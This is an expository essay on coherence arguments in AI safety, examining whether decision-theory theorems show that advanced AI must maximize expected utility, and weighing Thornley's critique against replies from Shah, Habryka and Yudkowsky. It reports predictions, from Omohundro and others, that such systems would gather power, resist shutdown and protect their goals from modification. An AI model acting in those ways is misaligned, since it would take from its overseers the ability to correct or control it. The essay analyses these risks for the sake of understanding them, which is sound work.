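# When a cited theorem does not apply: what is left of an argument about AI risk

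## What a theorem's failed hypothesis does and does not show

Coherence arguments are a family of arguments in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. People who make them try to predict how very capable AI systems will behave from the mathematics of rational choice, without knowing how anyone will build those systems. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro published an early version in 2007. In outline, the reasoning is:

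1. There are theorems according to which any agent that does not maximize expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility.

An agent here is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company or a program. An agent maximizes expected utility if, roughly, it picks the option with the highest average score under some fixed way of scoring outcomes. A strategy is dominated if it makes the agent lose something it cares about and gain nothing in return. Writers who accept the conclusion usually predict that an expected-utility maximizer would gather power and resources, and would resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals.

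The problem is the claim about theorems. The philosopher Elliott Thornley checked the usually cited results and reported, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), that none of them proves what is claimed. If he is right, the three lines do not prove their conclusion. It remains open whether advanced AI will behave like an expected utility maximizer anyway, and how much of the worry about such systems depended on the proof.

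### Theorems and their hypotheses

A theorem is a statement that follows by deduction alone. Most theorems have the form "if these conditions hold, then this conclusion holds", and the conditions are the theorem's hypotheses. For example, if a whole number is divisible by 4, then it is even. The hypothesis fails for both 6, which is even, and 7, which is odd. When the hypothesis fails, the theorem does not apply, and anyone who wants to know whether the number is even has to find out some other way.

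Some theorems give a condition that is necessary as well as sufficient for the conclusion. For example, a triangle has a right angle if and only if the squares of its two shorter sides add up to the square of the longest. If the condition of such a theorem fails, the conclusion is false, so a critic needs to check whether the cited theorem is of this kind.

Applying a theorem to anything outside mathematics requires a claim that the proof does not cover, namely that the thing meets the theorem's hypotheses. A critic can show that real AI systems violate a hypothesis, or make the weaker point that nobody has shown they satisfy it. Either objection blocks the use of the theorem, but only a demonstrated violation provides new information about the systems.

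Reading a failed hypothesis as a refutation is a mistake that logicians call denying the antecedent. It has the form "if P, then Q; not P; therefore not Q". If a shop is on fire, it is closed, but a shop that is not on fire may also be closed, for example because it is Sunday. Alan Turing discussed an argument of this form against thinking machines in 1950. The argument was that a man who lived by a definite set of rules would be no better than a machine, that there are no such rules, and that men therefore cannot be machines.

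A related mistake, the argument from fallacy, is to conclude that a claim is false because an argument for it is bad. Suppose a man expects rain tomorrow because his horoscope predicts it. His sister knows that horoscopes are worthless, so she concludes that it will stay dry. She is right about horoscopes, but this gives her no evidence about the weather. Pointing out her mistake doesn't make rain more likely either. Similarly, showing that critics of a claim about AI reasoned badly does not by itself make the claim more likely.

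Denying the antecedent is a fallacy because it treats the question as settled, but the failure of a hypothesis can still be evidence against the conclusion. For example, every whole number divisible by 4 is even. Half of all whole numbers are even, but only a third of those not divisible by 4 are. Learning that the hypothesis fails rules out one way for the conclusion to be true, so confidence in the conclusion should drop by however much of it depended on the hypothesis, which may be a lot or almost nothing.

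### Losing support and gaining counterevidence

The philosopher John Pollock drew a distinction that fits these cases. He studied defeasible reasoning, in which premises give good reason for a conclusion without guaranteeing it, so new information can defeat the inference. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, he starts with someone who has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells this person that not all swans are white. Pollock called this kind of evidence a rebutting defeater, meaning a reason to think the conclusion is false.

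Next Simon, whom the person trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. This removes the reason for relying on Herbert. It doesn't cast doubt on whether Herbert said what he said, and it isn't evidence about the colour of swans, since an incompetent ornithologist may still be right. Pollock called this kind of objection an undercutting defeater, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines in general terms as a reason to doubt that the usual relationship between premises and conclusion holds in the case at hand.

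Most readers have not checked the mathematics behind a cited theorem. They take the existence of a proof as a good reason to believe what the author draws from it, much as one might take Herbert's testimony. News that the theorem does not apply removes that reason, as Simon's remark did. (Thornley attacked a premise of a valid argument, whereas Pollock's undercutters attack a step that was never deductive, but the conclusion loses its support in the same way.) Rebutting evidence would be something like a highly capable AI system that reliably avoided dominated strategies while its choices fitted no scoring of outcomes.

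What to believe after an argument is undercut depends on what other arguments there are. Under Pollock's rule, a conclusion is justified if at least one undefeated argument supports it. In his example, Simon's remark cancels Herbert's testimony and so restores the original inference from the white swans, because nothing now defeats it. If there is no other argument, the right response is to withhold belief. Someone who has only undercut the case for a danger has no reason yet to call the system safe.

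Pollock's rule is all or nothing, but arguments about AI rarely are. Where the theorem seemed to support the claim that advanced AI must behave a certain way, the argument that survives without it may still support the weaker claim that advanced AI will tend to behave that way.

### Preference, expected utility and money pumps

The cited theorems are about preferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Decision Theory* (2015), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson explain that an agent prefers one option to another when it considers the first more desirable or more choice-worthy. An agent is indifferent when it considers two options equally good. Decision theorists model uncertain options as lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

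A utility function gives every outcome a number. The expected utility of a lottery L is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

where pₖ is the probability of outcome Oₖ and u(Oₖ) is its utility. The numbers come from the agent's own preferences. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If she finds a certain trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok gets 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales. Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would do as well, and Bangkok would then get 4.

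The AI Impacts page *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes maximizing expected utility as a procedure in which an agent assigns values and probabilities to outcomes, then chooses the action with the highest average value. The theorems require less. Under them, an agent counts as an expected utility maximizer if an observer could describe its choices as maximizing expected utility for some fixed utility function, even if the agent does no arithmetic.

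A strategy is dominated when some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. For anyone who cares about money, paying $30 for a train ticket is dominated if the next window sells the same ticket for $20 and has no queue.

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Suppose the traveller's preferences ran in a circle, so that she preferred Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. She holds a ticket to Amsterdam. She swaps it for Bangkok, swaps Bangkok for Cardiff, and then pays a dollar to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam. She now has her original ticket and one dollar less, and a trader could repeat the cycle. Had she refused every trade, she would have kept the ticket and the dollar, so the series was dominated by refusing. Donald Davidson and colleagues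 gave an early argument of this sort in 1955.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the best known of the cited results in the 1940s. Its main hypotheses are four axioms about an agent's preferences between lotteries.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. This is easy to accept for two investment portfolios. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steele and Stefánsson offer a harder comparison, between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Someone may have no view about which is better without judging them precisely equal, and philosophers call that state a preferential gap if it persists after a small improvement to either option. Whether completeness is plausible depends on what a preference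 is. If it is only a disposition to choose, completeness is almost guaranteed, because an agent that has to choose will choose something. If it is a judgment about which option is better, completeness can fail, because the agent may have made no such judgment. This matters in AI development because companies train models on people's choices between pairs of answers. As *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out, the people choosing generally cannot reply that two answers are incomparable. The data therefore look complete even if those people's preferences are not.

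Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. A car buyer could break this rule by comparing the first car with the second on speed, the second with the third on safety, and the first with the third on beauty.

Under the independence axiom, an agent that likes M at least as much as L should still do so after the same third lottery is mixed into both in the same proportion. The economist Maurice Allais found a case in which many people's choices violate this axiom. One of 100 numbered tickets is drawn. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, which leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 against a 33%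 chance of $2,500. Many of the same people now choose the 33% chance of $2,500. No utility function fits both choices, because if the utility of nothing is set at zero, the first requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller.

Continuity requires that if an agent ranks B between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be death, B the status quo and C a gain of $10. Many people say that no chance of death is worth $10, but the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small chance of death.

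According to the theorem, an agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent likes lottery M at least as much as lottery L exactly when EU(M) ≥ EU(L). The function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

Because the theorem holds in both directions, an agent that violates completeness is not an expected utility maximizer in the exact sense. The failed hypothesis does refute a claim here, but a narrow one. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* observed that an extremely powerful AI could satisfy every axiom except in one trivial situation that never comes up. No utility function would represent all its preferences, but a forecast of its behaviour would hardly change. The forecast could change much more if the agent had gaps in its preferences about most things that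 matter.

The theorem connects two descriptions of an agent's preferences, the four axioms and the utility function. It is not about trades, losses or dominated strategies. Getting from "this agent avoids dominated strategies" to "this agent satisfies the axioms" takes further arguments, usually money pumps, and those rest on assumptions about how the agent behaves over a series of choices. The traveller example counts only against circular preferences; completeness, independence and continuity each need their own argument. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) calls the result a "coherence theorem" but gives competition among agents as a separate reason to expect utility maximization, since agents with inconsistencies that others can exploit will tend to lose out.

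### Two opposite errors

One error is to credit a theorem with more than it proves. The appendix to *There are no coherence theorems* collects examples. In one, Omohundro says the expected utility theorem shows that a system can always represent its preferences with a utility function unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for no benefit. AI Impacts likewise says coherence arguments show that others can manipulate any agent who is not an expected utility maximizer into giving up things it values and getting nothing in return. Both summaries attribute the conclusion of a money-pump argument to a theorem that doesn't involve money pumps.

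This mistake is easy to make because a plain English summary has to leave out some hypotheses, and the important ones can be built into a definition. A mathematician who begins "let the agent name a price for every possible swap" has already assumed completeness without listing it as an axiom.

The opposite error is to reject an informal argument only because a theorem cited for it does not apply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, complained about this in a published discussion with the researcher Richard Ngo. He described people who look up a theorem, find that it takes infinitely many choices to identify a unique utility function, and ask how it can be relevant to agents that make finitely many. These readers understand the hypothesis correctly, but a limited number of choices means that several utility functions may fit an agent's behaviour, which is not evidence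 that none does.

Careful readers can still make either mistake. Thornley's appendix also quotes Yudkowsky, whose essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* treats a failure to fit expected utility as a sign that the agent must be following a dominated strategy somewhere. It also quotes Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who wrote in his well-known criticism of the step from coherence to goal-directed AI that an agent that departs from the theory "must be executing a dominated strategy".

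## The view that the argument fails with its theorem

Some critics hold that the coherence argument should be dropped if its theorem fails. They argue that nobody has given a good reason to expect advanced AI to maximize expected utility, and that people should not plan research or policy around a prediction without one. They can hold this view without claiming that advanced AI will fail to maximize expected utility. Most of the support for it comes from Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems*, which he posted in February 2023, about fifteen years after the argument began circulating.

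### What the cited theorems prove

Besides the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, Thornley examined the other results that people cite for the argument's first premise. Two of them, Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem, are closely related to that theorem. Like it, they derive a utility function from conditions on preferences and have nothing to do with dominated strategies. Savage's theorem also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. For example, an agent that would rather win $100 if it rains than $100 if it snows must think rain more likely. The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem does something similar with different axioms.

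A Dutch book is a set of bets that look fair to someone one by one but together guarantee a loss. Suppose a woman is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. She spends $1.20 and gets back $1. A bookmaker can do this to anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability, and can do something similar to anyone who revises beliefs by a nonstandard rule. But these results restrict only beliefs. Someone whose degrees of belief follow those rules might still have circular preferences, or no preference between most outcomes. Cox's theorem, which shows that degrees of belief satisfying certain axioms behave like probabilities, is also about belief.

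Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument needs. It concerns policies, which are plans that specify an action for everything the agent might observe. Suppose a doctor has three policies for treating patients after a test. Policy P scores 8 if the patient is ill and 3 if the patient is healthy, Q scores 4 and 9, and R scores 3 and 2. P dominates R because it scores higher in both cases, so R is not the best choice whatever the chance of illness. P has the highest expected score if that chance is above 60%, and Q does if the chance is below 60%. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a chance above zero.

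The theorem starts with a numerical score for every result, which already assumes complete and transitive preferences. If the doctor has no view on how to weigh a longer life against a less painful one, those results have no scores and the theorem does not apply. It therefore can't show that an agent needs complete preferences to avoid dominated strategies.

The remaining arguments are money pumps, and a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives one for each of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Thornley notes that the pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences, so they depend on the pump for completeness. Gustafsson wants to show that agents rationally ought to satisfy the axioms, but the argument about AI requires that advanced systems will in fact satisfy them.

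Several commenters thought Thornley's title unfair. One wrote that the same reasoning would justify a post called "There are no voting impossibility theorems". Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can meet a short list of fairness conditions, and it would be odd to deny that this theorem exists just because its hypotheses sometimes fail. Another commenter answered that the hypotheses of Arrow's theorem matter too. The theorem does not cover approval voting, in which people mark every candidate they find acceptable and rank nobody, so someone who cited it to prove that elections are bound to go badly would have overlooked a decent alternative.

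### Omohundro's derivation

The claim seems to have entered AI safety through Omohundro. In a talk published on his website (Self-Aware Systems, 2007), he observed that people were building AI from neural networks, evolutionary algorithms, theorem-provers and much else. He argued that the starting point would not matter, because any system that improves itself would try to remove its irrationalities and its vulnerabilities, the places where it could suffer loss or death, and so would converge on a small class of "rational economic systems".

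In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) predicted that self-improving systems would show four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. The mathematics is in an appendix. Omohundro set out to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern result from the avoidance of vulnerabilities alone, whereas other authors begin with axioms.

Thornley found that this derivation leaves out completeness. A money pump gives an agent a reason to avoid circular preferences. Omohundro moved from having no circular preferences to transitivity, and from transitivity to a full ranking of outcomes. Family relations show why neither step works. The relation "is a parent of" never runs in a circle, but it isn't transitive, because your grandmother is not your parent. "Is an ancestor of" is transitive, but it doesn't rank everyone, because neither of two cousins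 is an ancestor of the other.

Preferences can have the same structure. In Thornley's example, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. She prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. Her preferences aren't circular, but no utility function can represent them, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar, which must have different utilities. Thornley adds that Omohundro ignored continuity, and that his argument about gambles simplifies a 1987 paper in which Green assumed every axiom except independence.

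In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro predicted that AI systems would try to approximate rational economic behaviour, and concluded that almost all of them would protect their utility functions from modification. But he defined an AI as a system that has goals and acts to achieve them, as Shah pointed out in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Omohundro therefore reasons from goals to expected utility, and readers who cite the paper to show that any intelligent system will come to have goals mistake its premise for its conclusion.

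### Why critics would let the argument fall

People who made the coherence argument offered the theorem as a premise, so it is fair to judge the argument by it. In passages that Thornley collected, Yudkowsky even treats the number of theorems as evidence, since many results seem to point to expected utility from different directions and no rival theory has anything comparable. If Thornley is right, there is much less agreement among the results than this suggests. Some are about beliefs, and the ones about preferences assume completeness at the outset. Some readers objected that "coherence theorem" had only ever been a loose label. Thornley told them to use the label for whatever they liked. On any reading, he replied, the premise is either false or no support for the conclusion. (The philosopher David Thorstad has raised a related objection to theorems about power-seeking.)

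The argument also needs the theorem to reach a conclusion about all self-improving systems. Omohundro's claim that these systems will get rid of their vulnerabilities may be true even without a theorem. But his claim that they will all end up in one small class requires that every system outside the class has vulnerabilities, and only a theorem could have established that for every possible design. Without one, self-improvement might lead to many kinds of system, and the words "must" and "any" in the conclusion have no support.

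A commenter objected that almost nobody believes the strong version. The objection has some merit. AI Impacts, for example, considers what would follow if entities were merely likely to become more coherent, all else equal. Thornley answered that he was denying a more modest claim than the commenter supposed, namely that every agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. An author who predicts only a tendency toward maximizing expected utility still needs that claim, or some other reason to expect the tendency.

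Critics can also complain that the argument is hard to test. Suppose an agent pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it has wasted its money. If it cares about sequences of trades, it may have got exactly what it wanted. Thornley used this example against a reader who held that decision theory deals only with outward behaviour. Shah had already shown in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* how much freedom this allows. For any agent whose actions depend only on the history so far, one can define a utility function over histories h and actions a:

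U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent maximizes some utility function whatever it does, even if it is a robot that only twitches. A defender of the argument who can decide what the agent cares about after watching it will never be wrong, but will never predict anything either. A defender who responds to each refutation with a new justification, moving from the theorem to money pumps, then to competition between systems, then to the habits of engineers, has a similar problem. At some point a critic may reasonably ask what observation would count against the conclusion.

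This complaint has limits, because a repaired argument may be sound. Some of the later grounds also aren't new. Omohundro appealed to self-improvement in 2007, long before Thornley attacked the theorem, so a defender who relies on it today is not making up an excuse. The defender still needs to state the argument specifically enough that it could be shown to be wrong.

### Who has to prove what

One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* argued that complete preferences are a small fraction of the preferences an agent might have, and asked why anyone should expect minds to move toward them. That fraction shrinks as options are added. With two options, an agent can prefer either one, be indifferent, or have a gap, so three of the four possibilities are complete. With three options, 13 of the 29 transitive patterns of preference are complete. With seven, there are more than 9.5 million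 transitive patterns, and about one in 200 is complete.

This is a poor estimate of probability because training does not pick preferences at random. Almost all possible settings of a neural network produce gibberish, yet developers reliably find settings that produce grammatical sentences. Another commenter suggested that expected utility maximizers may be a simple and natural subset of agents, in which case a search for powerful agents could well find them.

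The count is more useful for deciding who owes an argument. Agents can have preferences without having complete ones, so anyone who predicts completeness has to give a reason. A critic tried to shift the burden and urged Thornley to describe a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Another reader offered three candidates:

- a system that leaves some options unranked because ranking everything would take too much computation;
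- a system that learned its values from humans, gaps included;
- a system that its developers trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations.

One commenter, by contrast, expected an advanced AI to think about whether the egg or the album was worth more, because computation takes few resources and the choices that matter for safety have high stakes. This is the right kind of reason to give for completeness, but it is a guess about how such systems will reason, and nobody has proved that reflection would settle every such comparison.

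### The critique in a policy debate

Soon afterwards, the AI researcher Nora Belrose cited Thornley's work in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), which argues, partly on historical grounds, that governments should not halt AI research. She wrote that before 2020, people working on alignment (the attempt to make AI do what its developers intend) had no general system to experiment on. In her view, their theorizing achieved very little and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. Her examples include "the idea that AIs will be rigid utility maximizing consequentialists", meaning agents that choose every action for its outcomes. She supports this example with three links and no further argument.

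Belrose links to *There are no coherence theorems* and *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, which reject the coherence argument at different steps. In the second, Shah granted that a superintelligent AI would look like an expected utility maximizer, but thought we could infer almost nothing about its behaviour from this. In the first, Thornley denied that it need look like one. Shah argued only that nobody can infer goals from intelligence alone, and he set aside the separate argument that humans are particularly likely to build systems with goals. RobertM, a commenter on Belrose's essay who followed the links, added that Shah had later said he thought people were likely to develop goal-directed agents, though not because of coherence theorems. RobertM concluded that none of the citations in the passage supported what Belrose had said.

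Belrose gives other reasons for optimism. Researchers can read and change everything inside a neural network, which they cannot do with a brain. She also argues that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, would almost surely weaken a secret plan to harm people, because such a plan does not improve performance. But these are mostly reasons to expect an AI to have the right goals, and an AI with the right goals could still maximize expected utility. Her most relevant remark came in the comments, where she called goals "somewhat useful fictions" for predicting a system's behaviour in some domains.

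The sentence with the links is an overcorrection if she meant that AIs will not be utility maximizers. The posts she linked show at most that certain arguments for that view fail, and she warns of "plausible-sounding-but-false speculations" in her next paragraph. If she meant only that researchers were wrong to treat utility maximization as inevitable, the posts support her. Her case against a pause doesn't depend on which she meant, because it rests mainly on the value of experimenting with more capable models, the difficulty of enforcing a pause, and the danger of a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends.

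Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who was weakly against a pause, replied with an argument missing from the sentence. People have been trying to build AIs that really want something to happen, and plan for it, since the field began. Byrnes argued that if they succeed, a very competent AI of that kind would seek power much as a rigid utility maximizer would. Neither Thornley's post nor Shah's addresses this argument.

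Thornley also argued that the obvious replacement for the missing theorem, the money pump for completeness, fails because an agent with preferential gaps can avoid it by following a simple policy about options it has already turned down. If he is right, the statement that the theorem was supposed to prove is false as well as unproven. He concluded only that money pumps give little reason to expect advanced AI to be representable as maximizing expected utility, not that it won't be. He also agreed with a critic that there are plausible arguments for goal-directed AI that have nothing to do with coherence.

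## The view that the argument never depended on the theorem

Many people who replied to Thornley accepted most of what he wrote about the individual theorems, but thought it barely weakened the case for worrying about AI. In their view, the theorems only illustrate or summarize good reasons to expect capable systems to pursue goals consistently, though they disagreed about what those reasons are.

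### Habryka's comparison with voting theory

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented that Thornley's reasoning would justify a post called "There are no voting impossibility theorems". He later explained that he had picked the example because he thinks those theorems don't cover voting methods that choose the winner partly by lottery. He would have welcomed a post about the cases that the theorems miss. He was annoyed by the idea of defining "voting impossibility theorem" as a proof that every voting system must make certain trade-offs, and then accusing everyone who had used the phrase of an error.

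A reader on another forum made the same comparison in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*. This reader thought the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem was important for understanding agents, whatever one thinks of its four axioms. Someone else suggested that "You don't need to maximise utility to avoid domination" would have been a less irritating title.

Habryka also denied that the people in Thornley's appendix believed that anything was true of all advanced AI. He pointed to Katja Grace (2021), who wrote that agents that depart from expected utility make worse choices "at least in some situations, though they may not arise". He added that Yudkowsky thinks someone could, with great difficulty, design a superintelligence that still believes a logical falsehood after reflecting on it, and such a system would violate the axioms too.

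The appendix partly supports him. Few of the quoted authors predict that every advanced AI will fit expected utility theory exactly, but several do say that the theorems establish a universal result. Besides the passages from Yudkowsky and Shah mentioned earlier, a post called *AGI will have learnt utility functions* refers to results showing that any agent without a consistent utility function is exploitable.

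Thornley answered that "the relevant situations may not arise" was a different objection from his. Another commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* explained the difference. Habryka had imagined an AI that satisfies the axioms except in one trivial case. A strong enough opponent could exploit that AI by steering the world into the trivial case. Humans probably couldn't, so to us the AI would look like an expected utility maximizer. Thornley had described an agent that nobody could exploit even in principle. If he is right that such agents are possible, an AI could, without losing anything, depart from expected utility maximization in ways that humans would notice.

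Habryka also said that completeness seemed "quite reasonable" to him. If he is right, the theorem applies after all, or nearly does. But here he is defending one of the theorem's hypotheses, which leaves the argument as dependent on the theorem as before.

### Shah's money-pump theorem

Rohin Shah had criticized the coherence argument in 2018, but he thought Thornley's main claim was confused. Thornley had written that theorems need no substantive assumptions, whereas money-pump arguments do. Shah replied that a theorem typically has the form "Suppose X, then Y", and asked what X was if not an assumption. Thornley called it an antecedent. "If James is a bachelor, then James is unmarried" is true whether or not James is a bachelor, so someone can assert it without assuming anything about James. They had no real disagreement about logic, because X becomes an assumption in Shah's sense as soon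 as someone applies the theorem to an AI.

To show that coherence theorems exist, Shah then proved one. Take a finite set of possible worlds. For any two worlds x and y, let A(x, y) be the amount of money the agent would pay to move from x to y, with a negative number meaning that someone would have to pay the agent. A money pump is a sequence of moves that ends where it began and for which the agent's payments add up to more than zero. The theorem is:

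If no money pump exists, then whenever A(x, y) > 0 and A(y, z) > 0, it follows that A(z, x) < 0.

For the proof, suppose that A(z, x) were zero or more. The agent could then go from x to y, from y to z, and from z back to x, and its total payment would be

A(x, y) + A(y, z) + A(z, x) > 0.

That is a money pump, which contradicts the hypothesis.

Suppose the traveller from the earlier example would pay $5 to swap Amsterdam for Bangkok and $3 to swap Bangkok for Cardiff. If nobody can pump her for money, she must demand at least $8 to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam. Otherwise, she could make all three swaps and end up back with Amsterdam and less money than she started with.

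Shah pointed out that the definition of A already assumes completeness, because it gives a price for every pair of worlds. The definition also makes the price depend only on the two worlds, so the agent's history can't affect it. This rules out the policy that Thornley recommends for agents with preferential gaps, because an agent that follows it has to remember what it turned down. One might also doubt that anyone will be around to exploit the agent with a money pump.

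Shah argued more broadly that an author who translates a theorem into English should state the conclusion and any hypothesis that readers might reject. In Shah's view, readers shouldn't expect a full list of the hypotheses, and it was unreasonable to accuse people of a mistake because they hadn't given one.

Thornley accepted that Shah had proved a theorem and was happy for him to call it a coherence theorem. But the theorem concerns only agents whose preferences run in a circle, so it doesn't establish the first premise of the coherence argument. It also doesn't involve probabilities, so it can't justify weighting utilities by them.

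Shah thought a stronger version would establish transitivity, and that the complete class theorem would then finish the argument for any agent with complete preferences, leaving completeness as the only gap. Thornley replied that the theorem requires a stronger kind of transitivity, which covers options the agent likes equally, and that Gustafsson's money pump for this stronger kind also depends on completeness.

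Thornley agreed that authors often have to leave hypotheses out of summaries, but he didn't think this explained the quotations he had collected. An author who had the complete class theorem in mind could have written "an agent with complete and transitive preferences" with only a few more words, and would have had no reason to cite Cox's theorem or Savage's. I find no good answer to this in the exchange. Completeness also deserved a mention by Shah's own standard, because many readers would reject it.

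By the end, Shah and Thornley agreed on most of the facts. Shah accepted that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, though he found the definition odd and still doubted that people had been making a major error. In his view, nobody can argue for AI risk from coherence theorems alone, because one also has to argue that AI will be goal-directed. He and Thornley both thought that people could argue this plausibly without appealing to coherence. Losing the theorem therefore changes little for Shah, who never thought it could support the conclusion by itself.

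### Yudkowsky's many theorems

Yudkowsky expects much more from the mathematics. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), he sets out to explain why anyone should use expected utility to think about advanced AI, and warns that its academic popularity is not a reason to do so. He works through small examples in which an agent that wastes nothing behaves as if it used consistent numbers.

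One example is about a hospital administrator called Robert, who wants to save as many lives as he can on a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three, and $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses saves an expected hundred. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the other two, he saves one person when $110,000 of the same money would have saved an expected 103. If he can't save more lives by moving money around, his choices will look as though he had put a price on a life, for example by accepting everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and refusing everything that costs more. He may never have thought of such a number, and might be horrified by it.

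In another example, Alice starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and an orange, three apples fewer than she started with. Yudkowsky argues that whenever no set of relative prices fits Alice's trades, she could have rearranged them and ended up with more of some fruit and no less of any other.

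The fruit example matters here because Alice doesn't need complete preferences, only a preference for more fruit. But the argument works only if the trades are small enough, a limitation that Yudkowsky mentions in Robert's case. Suppose Alice must choose one of three baskets, containing ten apples, ten oranges, or four of each. The mixed basket isn't dominated, since each of the other baskets lacks one of the fruits. Yet no fixed prices would make it the best choice. If an apple is worth at least as much as an orange, the mixed basket is worth at most eight apples, so the ten apples are better. If an orange is worth more, the ten oranges are better.

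Yudkowsky describes these examples as members of a large family of theorems, of which he says he knows less than 5%, and he does not rest his case on any one of them. "All roads lead to Rome", he writes. He concedes that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but answers that a powerful AI that goes in circles in some way too subtle for humans to see will still look consistent to us. On this view, a critic who finds a failed hypothesis in one theorem has removed only one of many theorems that support the conclusion.

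In his discussions with Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that to understand utility as he does, people would have to do a few dozen exercises, each time taking an agent whose choices supposedly don't fit expected utility and working out how to get money out of it. People learn mathematics this way, and often develop good intuitions. But someone who practises only on agents that can be exploited will come to expect that all agents can be. An agent that has preferential gaps and remembers what it turned down would be a useful exercise because, if Thornley is right, there is no way to get money out of it.

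One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* tried to shift the burden of proof back to Thornley. The commenter said that the complete class theorem doesn't apply to a rock, because a rock has no preferences, but that nobody would count this as a refutation. The commenter asked for an example of a powerful system, able to steer the future, that neither looked like an expected utility maximizer nor wasted anything. Thornley replied that a rock is a bad example, since it can be described as indifferent between all options, which would give it complete preferences. He offered instead an arbitrarily powerful agent with a preferential gap among its options. The commenter was not satisfied and wanted to see what this agent would do in a series of situations.

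### Whether the theorems are independent

Scientists also use agreement among imperfect models as evidence, a practice philosophers call robustness analysis. The biologist Richard Levins defended it in 1966. Every model in population biology simplifies, so any single result might come from the simplifications. He suggested treating the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways. If they agree, the result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." He used three different models to argue that species in uncertain environments evolve broad niches.

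Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober criticized this reasoning in 1993. If we know that at least one of the models is true, then whatever they all imply is true. But if all of them may be false, it is much less clear why their agreement should be evidence for what they imply. Orzack and Sober also asked what it means for models to be independent. Models that share an assumption may agree because of it, and in that case their agreement is not evidence about the species.

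The comparison needs a small adjustment, because the theorems are true but advanced AI systems may not satisfy their hypotheses. If each theorem relied on quite different hypotheses, an AI that didn't satisfy one theorem's hypotheses would probably satisfy another's, and Yudkowsky's argument would be a good one. The six results usually cited compare as follows.

| Result | What it is about | Does it assume completeness? |
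|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences between lotteries | Yes, as an axiom |
| Savage | Preferences between actions | Yes, in the first axiom |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences between propositions | Yes, as a condition on the ranking |
| Complete class theorem | Choice of a policy | Yes, because every result has a score |
| Dutch book arguments | Degrees of belief | Not about preferences, but each bet has a single fair price |
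| Cox | Degrees of belief | Not about preferences, but each statement's plausibility is a single number |

All four results about preferences or policies assume completeness, and the two about belief, in their usual forms, make a similar assumption about belief. Someone may have no idea whether rain next Tuesday is more or less likely than a stranger having a sister, but Cox's theorem assumes from the start that they assign a number to each. So none of these results applies to an AI with preferential gaps.

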